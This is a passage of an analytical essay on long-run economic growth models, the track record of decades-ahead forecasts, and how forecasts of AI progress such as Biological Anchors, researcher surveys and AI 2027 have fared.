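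He was less sure when this would happen. If the current era ends after output has grown by about as much as it did in the hunting or farming era, the next should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of comparing the eras gave dates from 2067 to 2120. The final version of the paper, Hanson (2000), says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a change of this kind within a century.

That caution seems right, because there have been only two changes of era in the human economy. Hanson gets a third by counting the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier era, but brain size isn't a measure of output.

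The forecast also depends on how the model combines the eras. Hanson's other version adds four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. It fits almost as well as the preferred version, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but its possible doubling times for the next era range from about 18 days to four years.

Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next century. World output grew 37-fold. The four exponentials came impressively close, predicting 35-fold growth, but his preferred version predicted only 22-fold. Since then, the preferred version has overestimated growth. Its figures imply that the world economy should have been growing by about 5.5% a year in 2020, but growth averaged under 4% a year from 2000 to 2019.

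### Roodman's random histories

Roodman returned to a continuous curve but allowed for chance. He used estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, larger economies tend to grow faster, and random shocks have lasting effects. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy also tends to slow its later growth.

David Roodman fitted the model to the historical record, then simulated 10,000 possible futures from 2019 onwards. In the median case, output becomes infinite in 2047, with a 95% margin of 16 years either way. The estimated chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69. Tom Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, notes that the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth of at least 30% by 2043, while standard extrapolations put growth at about 3% or less.

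These probabilities allow for random shocks and for errors in the estimated numbers, but they hold only if the equation is right. Von Foerster and his colleagues made the same assumption when they gave their date a margin of only 5.5 years. Any reasonable doubt about the equation is far larger than 1 in 10^69, so that figure is almost useless for estimating the real chance of an explosion.

Roodman tested the equation by using it to predict each data point from the earlier ones. If the equation were right, the actual results would be spread evenly across the percentiles of its predictions. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile each time, and all four results since 1990 were low. Growth sped up more than the equation predicted during the Industrial Revolution and has been slower and steadier than predicted in recent decades.

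Doubling times also show the slowdown. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on figures from the economic historian Brad DeLong, reports that successive doublings of world output since the year 0 took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that took longer. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the past half-century fell far behind the long-run trend.

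There are good reasons to expect slow growth to continue. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman considers it reasonable to expect growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, because population growth is slowing and poor countries will have less catching up to do. He built the model to test that view against history. He doesn't believe its projection that output will become infinite, but he takes it as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run. When he added natural resources to a related model, growth exploded, used up the resources and then collapsed.

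### How reliable are the ancient figures?

Both readings of history depend on very uncertain numbers. Much of this work is based on DeLong's estimates, and DeLong (2026), in the course outline *WEEK 2*, describes figures for the longest run of history as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses". Kremer used population estimates by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who denied pulling their numbers out of the sky but then conceded that they sometimes had, though "not often".

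Estimates of ancient output don't provide a check independent of the population figures, because errors in those figures carry over into output. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so researchers estimate output mainly by multiplying population by a subsistence income. Roodman's series, for example, starts with four million people living on $400 a year each.

Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that pre-modern data are too poor to establish a smooth acceleration. In Kremer's table, for example, population growth averaged 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, then nearly doubled to 0.073% between then and 1600. But if we start in 5000 BC and stop in 1500, growth averaged about 0.07% a year before the year 1 and 0.06% after it, which looks more like a single farming era with steady growth.

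But this result isn't reliable either. Kremer's table gives 170 million people for the year 1. If the true number was half that, the growth rate nearly doubled afterwards, from about 0.06% to 0.11% a year. If it was twice Kremer's figure, the rate fell from about 0.08% to 0.015%. An error of this size in one estimate can therefore change whether growth appears to speed up, hold steady or slow down.

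Defenders of a smooth curve can reply that the data since 1500 are better and show growth speeding up over several centuries. Three separate exponentials fit this period badly. But a change from a farming economy to an industrial one could take centuries, and growth during the change might look like a smooth acceleration. The data since 1500 cover only one such change, so they can't show whether it was part of a longer pattern.

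In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Roodman accepted that the data may be too poor for us to learn more from advanced mathematics than from ordinary argument. He also pointed out that almost any curve will "fit" if nobody says how large the errors should be. That is a fair criticism of Hanson's comparison between his eras and a hyperbola. The hyperbola had an average error of 10%, but it had only two or three adjustable numbers, while the eras had eight. More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, whether or not they predict the future better.

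If growth follows a smooth hyperbola, it should already be speeding up sharply, but if it comes in eras, it could stay near 3% a year for decades and then jump with little warning. Slow growth since the 1970s is evidence against the hyperbola, but two earlier jumps aren't enough to establish whether or when another will come.

### Could AI restore the loop?

Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that slower population growth cancelled a singularity that had been on its way, and that AI might bring it back by turning money into researchers. In the farming era, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, but today it mostly makes people richer. If AI systems could do research, companies could spend the extra output on chips to run more of them.

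Roodman gives an example of how this could speed up growth. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each input rises from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Standard growth models rule out this acceleration by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates, whatever the economy produces.

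Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort could grow about 25-fold. This is because the computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency with which AI uses it grows about tenfold. If AI did 1% as much research as humans this year, at that rate it would do about 25% as much next year and about six times as much the year after. Total research effort would barely change at first, then multiply within two years.

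The paper predicts that this will produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. That requires current trends to last until AI matches human researchers, and for some time afterwards. But even if efficiency stopped improving, the 2.5-fold growth in computing power would be far faster than the growth in human research. The bigger uncertainty is whether more AI effort would lead to proportionately more progress.

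For that to happen, AI would have to do nearly all the research. If people still had to choose the problems or judge the results, adding more AI systems would soon stop helping. Companies would also have to keep turning output into computing power. Spending on chips can grow faster than the economy only while it is a small share of the total, so AI would eventually have to raise output across the economy, not just improve software.

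Ideas must also not become too hard to find. Kremer's more general equation gives a test that uses the return to research, r, this time for the whole economy and not just for software. In the farming era, 1% more research effort eventually improved technology by r%, which supported (r ÷ s)% more people. Growth therefore accelerates if

r ÷ s > 1

So r has to be greater than land's share. Kremer illustrated his model with technology improving by 2% a year and population growing by 1%, which implies that r is 2. If research effort actually grows by 4% a year, r is only 0.5. Both values are above land's share of one-third, so the farming-era loop could have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

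With AI, artificial researchers would replace people in this equation, and land would stand for every input that money can't quickly multiply. Those inputs could include power supplies, raw materials, slow experiments and decisions that the law reserves for humans. If r is 0.5, growth accelerates only while their combined share is below one-half. But if research became almost free, the inputs that were still scarce could take a growing share of costs and stop the acceleration. We can't estimate at what point that would happen from farming-era data, because researchers were never close to free in that era.

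Economic forecasts for AI vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects scenarios in which AI adds only 0.12 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade and others in which growth reaches 30% a year by 2028. The history of population can't narrow that range much, but it suggests that the loop could work again if AI can replace human researchers and the other inputs can expand with it.

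Even a restored loop could break if people stopped reinvesting. Population growth slowed while food was becoming more plentiful, because parents wanted fewer children. Similarly, investors might stop funding data centres that AI companies could still build, or governments might limit construction. The curve of past growth wouldn't predict either decision. As in the 1970s, the change would appear in growth rates long before it appeared in the totals.

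## How accurate have forecasts made decades ahead been?

Forecasters have predicted world population decades ahead to within a few per cent, and simple trend lines have given useful forecasts of technology costs up to 20 years ahead. Forecasts of border changes and of the economy over 50 years have been less accurate, and nobody has a good measure of how well people foresee inventions. There is little evidence in any of these areas because few old forecasts were clear enough to score.

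### Why old forecasts teach so little

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed forecasts made at least ten years ahead for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to rely on its own long-range forecasts. His main finding was that past exercises are hard to learn from. Many forecasts were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000 could mean a single universal vaccine or the wide use of several ordinary ones. Another forecast from that year was that there would be a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users.

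Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the researchers who tried to score it found figures only for other years and had to do some guesswork.

Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, and few of the exercises can be compared with a baseline. Muehlhauser found that few groups had any plan to check their forecasts, so they had little incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies later checked how the forecasts turned out.

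*Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) cites a 2012 review by Carie Mullins, which found that short-term technology forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and numerical forecasts more accurate than verbal ones. That seems plausible, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by the review's estimate of how well random guesses would have done. He commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts, then advised against drawing major conclusions from it. The follow-up treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a particular year, which led to some strange verdicts.

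### Population and the economy

Muehlhauser's review includes a 1980 forecast that world population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was 4% too high. The United Nations came slightly closer in 1958, when it projected about 6.3 billion.

Population is easy to forecast partly because most of the people who will be alive in 20 years are alive already. The 1980 forecast was less accurate if we measure only the growth. It predicted an increase of 2.25 billion, and the actual increase was 2 billion, an error of about 12%. It also did little better than assuming a constant growth rate. Population was growing by roughly 1.8% a year in 1975, and 25 years at that rate would have given 6.4 billion.

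Population projections are also less accurate for individual countries than for the world, because the countries' errors partly cancel out in the world total. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review by the US National Research Council, found that projections for single countries were off by about 5% on average after five years and 17% after thirty.

Economic forecasts are harder because growth and inflation can change quickly. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) tested six statistical models on 136 data series, such as inflation in Italy or interest rates in Sweden, most of which run from the 1870s to 2020. They fitted each model to the first 48 years of data and forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. Each forecast was a range meant to contain the true average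 68% of the time.

No single model worked for every quantity. For quantities that tend to return to an average, such as economic growth, one of the best models predicted a drift back towards it. For quantities that wander, such as interest rates, the best model predicted no change, with a margin of error that grew over time. The table shows how often the true value fell within each model's 68% range.

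| Average over the next | Growth, inflation and similar: median series | Middle half of series | Interest rates and similar: median series | Middle half of series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 70% | 61–80% | 70% | 58–77% |
| 25 years | 66% | 53–78% | 72% | 39–84% |
| 50 years | 54% | 28–80% | 78% | 44–89% |

Both models were reasonably well calibrated at 10 years and still acceptable overall at 25, although the 25-year results varied a lot between series. Lunsford and West concluded that none of their six models was well calibrated at 50 years. But a century of forecasts contains only about two separate 50-year periods, so their data provide little evidence about how well any method works over that span.

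The narrowest ranges were unreliable. The model that treated each year as independent of the last nearly always produced them, and for growth and similar quantities its ranges contained the true 50-year average in only 27% of cases. Small errors in average growth also compound. An economy that grows one percentage point a year less than expected for 50 years ends up almost 40% smaller than forecast.

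### Borders and nuclear weapons

The best test of human judgement over 25 years comes from questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the 25 years had passed, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change. Tetlock chose countries where a change was possible but unlikely. At 25 years, the answer was yes for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

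The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. One baseline always predicts no change. The other always predicts the true average frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Question | No change | True frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
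| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts on nuclear weapons forecast well despite spending only about a minute on each country. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, experts were no more accurate than non-experts, and both groups' accuracy fell faster over longer periods than it did for nuclear weapons.

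*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), the researchers' reply to three commentators, discusses political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation for why expertise helps more in forecasting nuclear proliferation than border changes. In his account, a country needs a few known things to build a nuclear weapon, including money, technology and leaders who think it is worth the sanctions, and a specialist can learn to check for these. Borders change for many local reasons, so an expert on secession in Canada may know little about Sudan.

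The result depends on very few events, though, because India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries on the list that openly went nuclear. The experts also gave Iran a 52% chance of doing so, higher than the non-experts did, but it hadn't by 2022. When Tetlock and colleagues assumed instead that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia all had the bomb, the experts' lead shrank but didn't disappear.

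Still, these results count against the strongest form of pessimism. In 2015, Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and occasional lucky hits. Sceptics can fairly reply that he later found an exception by choosing slow-changing subjects in a relatively calm period.

Forecasts of very rare events are much harder to judge, because a single outcome can decide which group scores better. In 1997, the nuclear experts gave an average 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, while the non-experts gave 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had used one between 2007 and 2022.

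A long quiet period says less about such risks than people might expect. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, independently of other years, then

chance of at least one in T years = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 5%, the world would still have about a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without one, so the absence of nuclear war from 1997 to 2022 can't rule out a risk that high. The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk builds up over time. When they gave an event a chance of 10% or more over five years, their forecasts for longer periods were usually lower than compounding that risk would imply.

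### Technologies with a steady trend

Technology costs give far more data, because researchers can go back to any past year and test what a simple method would have predicted. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. They modelled cost as a random walk with drift:

log of cost next year = log of cost this year + μ + random surprise

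Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. An ordinary trend line assumes that surprises are temporary. If a shortage pushes the price up, the trend line predicts that the price will soon return to its old path. In a random walk, the next forecast starts from the new price, so surprises accumulate.

The forecaster has to estimate μ from past data, which adds a second source of error. The expected squared error is

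K² × (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly surprise, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes, which must be more than three. The term τ comes from future surprises and τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend. The two are equal when τ = m. Beyond that point, the forecaster's main problem is that she doesn't know the true trend.

Ten years of data contain nine yearly changes, so m is 9 and (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) is 1.33.

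| | 5 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Future surprises, τ | 5 | 20 |
| Misjudged trend, τ²/9 | 2.8 | 44.4 |
| Expected squared error, in units of K² | 10.4 | 85.9 |
| Typical error, in units of K | 3.2 | 9.3 |

Looking four times as far ahead makes the typical error almost three times as large. For solar panels, K is about 0.15 and the cost has fallen by about 10% a year. With ten years of such data, the central forecast for the cost of panels is 61% of today's price in 5 years and 14% in 20 years. A typical error multiplies or divides the 5-year figure by 1.6 and the 20-year figure by 4, so the 20-year range is about 3% to 54% of today's price.

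Even this range is too narrow, because Farmer and Lafond found that actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. They attribute the difference to surprises coming in runs, so that one unusually good year tends to follow another. When they allowed for this, the model matched the errors well at almost every forecast distance up to 20 years. In the solar example, the correction widens the 20-year range to roughly 2% to 87%.

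A longer record reduces forecast error but can't eliminate it. With 34 years of data instead of ten, the basic formula's typical error for a 20-year forecast falls from 9.3 K to 5.9 K. With unlimited data it would still be 4.5 K, because future surprises would remain.

In their main test, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using six years of data. Technologies sometimes depart from their trends, but not often or sharply enough to have made the method useless. Over the longest forecast periods, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though few records were long enough to test this.

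Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies may make their method look better than it is. They began with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over the whole period of the data, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which trends would last. Farmer and Lafond say that their basic results didn't depend on which data they left out. They also point out that shared information or vested interests can bias forecasts if experts are asked instead. For decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

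Some forecasters expect cost to fall with the total amount produced instead of with time, a rule known as Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two approaches and found that their errors were usually similar in direction and size. This suggests that forecasts based on effective compute instead of time may not avoid large errors about AI progress either.

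### Inventions and new uses

Good evidence is scarcer for forecasts of things that don't exist yet. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory had experts score 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020, and the experts rated them quite accurate overall. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did better than forecasts about physical effects, such as new kinds of weapon. But computing already followed a strong trend by the 1990s, so some of the forecasts about information were probably closer to trend forecasts than to predictions of inventions.

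For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, commissioned researchers to score the non-fiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Excluding ambiguous predictions, they marked a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's correct, and about a quarter of Heinlein's. Karnofsky took this as a sign that long-range forecasting isn't hopeless.

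The software engineer Dan Luu disagreed in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He thought the scoring was too generous, and when he checked predictions by several well-known futurists, he found that most of the futurists were usually wrong. Counting hits can't settle the disagreement, because a hit rate of 45% is excellent if each prediction had a one-in-ten chance of coming true, but poor if each was nearly certain. The writers rarely gave probabilities for their predictions, and nobody asked ordinary readers at the time to make the same predictions for comparison.

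### What kind of question is the future of intelligence?

Population forecasts can be good because people live for decades and their number changes by only a percent or two a year. But AI is changing much faster. METR's time horizons have grown about 3.6-fold a year since 2019, so almost all of the ability forecast for 2050 would have to come from growth that hasn't happened yet.

AI is more like the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, but it is improving faster than any of them. They found that technologies that improve faster also do so less predictably. K, which measures this unpredictability, was on average about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement on a log scale. If the same rule held for time horizons, K would be about 1, and a 25-year forecast based on yearly data from 2019 to 2026 would typically be off by a factor of more than 400,000 in either direction.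 This is a rough illustration, since time horizons aren't costs and the rule may not hold at such speeds. It also assumes that growth stays exponential, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The formula can't be used for the faster pace since 2024, because yearly data give only two changes, which is too few.

The formula also assumes a constant average rate. Farmer and Lafond note that computers have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and that a constant rate may be a fair approximation only for 50 years or less. If AI's growth rate keeps rising, the approximation could fail much sooner.

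AI progress is also harder to measure. A watt of solar capacity meant the same thing in 1980 as in 2010. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues point out in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) that intelligence is hard to define and measure even in people, and that there was at the time no accepted measure of progress towards broad goals such as human-level AI. Newer measures like time horizons help, but researchers have to keep replacing the tasks as models master them. A 25-year trend would therefore have to join tests that may not measure quite the same thing.

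The nuclear experts succeeded at an easier task than forecasting advanced AI. By 1988 nuclear weapons had existed for more than forty years, so the experts knew what it took to build one and had to judge only which countries would do it. Advanced AI also needs a few things that specialists can track, such as chips, electricity and money, but nobody knows what it takes to build a superintelligence, or whether today's methods are enough. A fairer comparison would be a forecast made in the 1920s that someone would build an atomic bomb by 1945, and Muehlhauser found no well-scored collection of forecasts like that.

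## How have forecasts of AI fared?

Since 2020, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, and people who gave dates for human-level AI have mostly moved them earlier. It is too early to score those dates, but we can check the assumptions behind them and the short-run predictions that came with them. Some forecasters have also revised their dates often enough that we can partly judge how much they knew.

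### Biological Anchors

The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report for Open Philanthropy. Her median date for the arrival of transformative AI was in the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes transformative AI as AI that brings a transition as impressive as the Industrial Revolution.

She first asked how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she averaged several guesses from biology, giving more weight to the ones she found more plausible. One of the lowest was the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, that is about 10^24 operations in thirty years, only ten times what it took to train GPT-3, the most advanced AI of the time. The highest guess was the computation performed by all animal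 brains over the course of evolution.

Cotra then projected how much computation developers could afford, based on rising budgets and falling chip prices, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount they needed. At a steady growth rate, the date follows from a division:

years to wait = log(computation required ÷ computation available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

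Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares the inputs to Cotra's forecast with later figures from Epoch AI. Cotra came close on spending and chip prices, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She ignored the growing length of training runs. Her worst error was on algorithms, which she expected to become 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 200%, a threefold gain.

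Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, which found a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years, or about 70% a year. She used a lower rate for transformative AI because researchers could not yet optimise for it directly, as they can for a narrow test. The study had used an easy task, and later research showed that efficiency can improve about ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

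An example with round numbers shows how much this input matters. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3. Suppose also that the computing power available for training grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates, for the first ten years. After that, budgets stop growing, and cheaper chips alone increase computing power by 1.5-fold a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years to wait | Date, counting from 2020 |
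|---|---|---|
| 30% (Cotra's estimate) | 28 | 2048 |
| 70% (the image study) | 20 | 2040 |
| 200% (Epoch AI's later estimate) | 13 | 2033 |

In this example, Cotra's figure delays AI by almost 16 years, and about half of the delay comes from her decision to lower the published estimate. The delay would be only about six years if budgets kept growing at the same rate, because the extra spending would partly make up for slower progress in algorithms.

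Another explanation, from a commenter at Astral Codex Ten, is that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance. If Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithms, she might have changed some other input to keep the date reasonable-sounding. She had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022, but this doesn't settle whether the commenter is right, because the evidence and her peers' opinions had both changed by then.

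The retrospective calls her forecast twenty years too late, but only by comparison with current forecasts, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. She could still turn out to be right if AI progress stalls. Nobody has been able to check her guesses about how much computation transformative AI needs, because nobody has built it.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. Most questions in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) were identical to those from 2016 and 2022, so new wording can't explain much of the change in the answers.

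*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. A smaller group surveyed a year earlier had given 2060. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation, and the 50% date was 2116.

The two dates are 69 years apart, even though machines that could outperform people at every task could presumably do every job. Researchers who give such different answers to nearly the same question probably don't have a firm view of when either will happen, so the 13-year drop between surveys should be interpreted cautiously.

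The survey's forecasts for nearer milestones look better. Researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. AI can probably already do the two programming tasks, given how far METR's time horizons have risen. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a later survey by AI Impacts, sums up its results in its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

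Forecasts on the website Metaculus shifted even more. The median date for the first general AI moved from around 2070 in 2020 to around 2031 by the end of 2024. To count as general, a single system must pass a long Turing test, score well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. An AI that could do any office job but couldn't control a robot would fail, so this question could give a later date than one about mental work alone.

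### Short-run questions with known answers

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the AI results that happened.

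| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results weren't independent, since better language models improved all four, so the tournament is closer to one large surprise than to four separate failures. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. If the results always occurred together, the chance would be up to 2.3% by the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% by the experts'.

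The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all the questions, individual superforecasters and experts were not more accurate than a simple extension of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

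Short-run accuracy also did not help identify whose long-range views to trust. People who did well on the 38 questions were no more or less worried about threats to humanity by 2100 than people who did badly. A better test will come in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave a 9% chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel on AI. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That forecast implies growth of about 17% a year and is close to the middle of the International Energy Agency's range. The panel seems to have been less successful at forecasting AI ability. The institute thinks recent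 benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters who expected fast progress did better over one year. At the start of 2025, several hundred people, most with some experience in AI, predicted that year's results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that as a group they were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care. This good result doesn't make their 2030 date reliable, just as accuracy in the earlier tournament didn't show who was right about 2100.

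In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a wider group of forecasters over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd’s own estimates from March 2025 also underestimated the pace. But this period came just after AI progress sped up, so anyone who had extended the older trend would have looked too cautious.

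### AI 2027 and its grades

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI automates its own development during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario made so many specific predictions that the group could later measure how far actual progress lagged behind it.

The *AI 2027* scenario was faster than its team's median forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written when the scenario came out, says that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely single year for the intelligence explosion (a rapid takeoff driven by AI research), but his median was already 2028. Other team members had later medians. The post suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures the team considered.

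*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, something the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take about 37 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August 2026 to between 70% and 90%.

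The average covers predictions that differed widely in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of AI 2027's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of its published curve, which was drawn incorrectly. For a reader in 2025 who relied on the published graph, 0.66 is the fairer measure.

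A comment on Second Thoughts, an AI blog, raises a more basic objection. The forecasters themselves estimated that the speed-up AI was giving to AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted, and the 65% average relied mostly on measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. One of the forecasters replied that revenue, which depends on whether customers find AI useful, had since overtaken the prediction. That is a reasonable answer about the economy, but the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up research, the prediction that had scored lowest.

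### Four sets of dates in nineteen months

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are easy to misread because they refer to different milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI |
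| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

This table shows how the median dates of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have changed.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
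| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The first revision came at the end of 2025, when the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the model behind AI 2027 and predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because it assumed a smaller speed-up from partly automated research. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* reported this as a move from 2027 to the 2030s. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new median.

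The most likely year in a forecast and the median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and less to each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2030. Someone who confused the two would report a three-year delay when the forecast had not changed. Kokotajlo did push his forecast back, but by less than that. In a post quoted by The Independent, he said his timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still".

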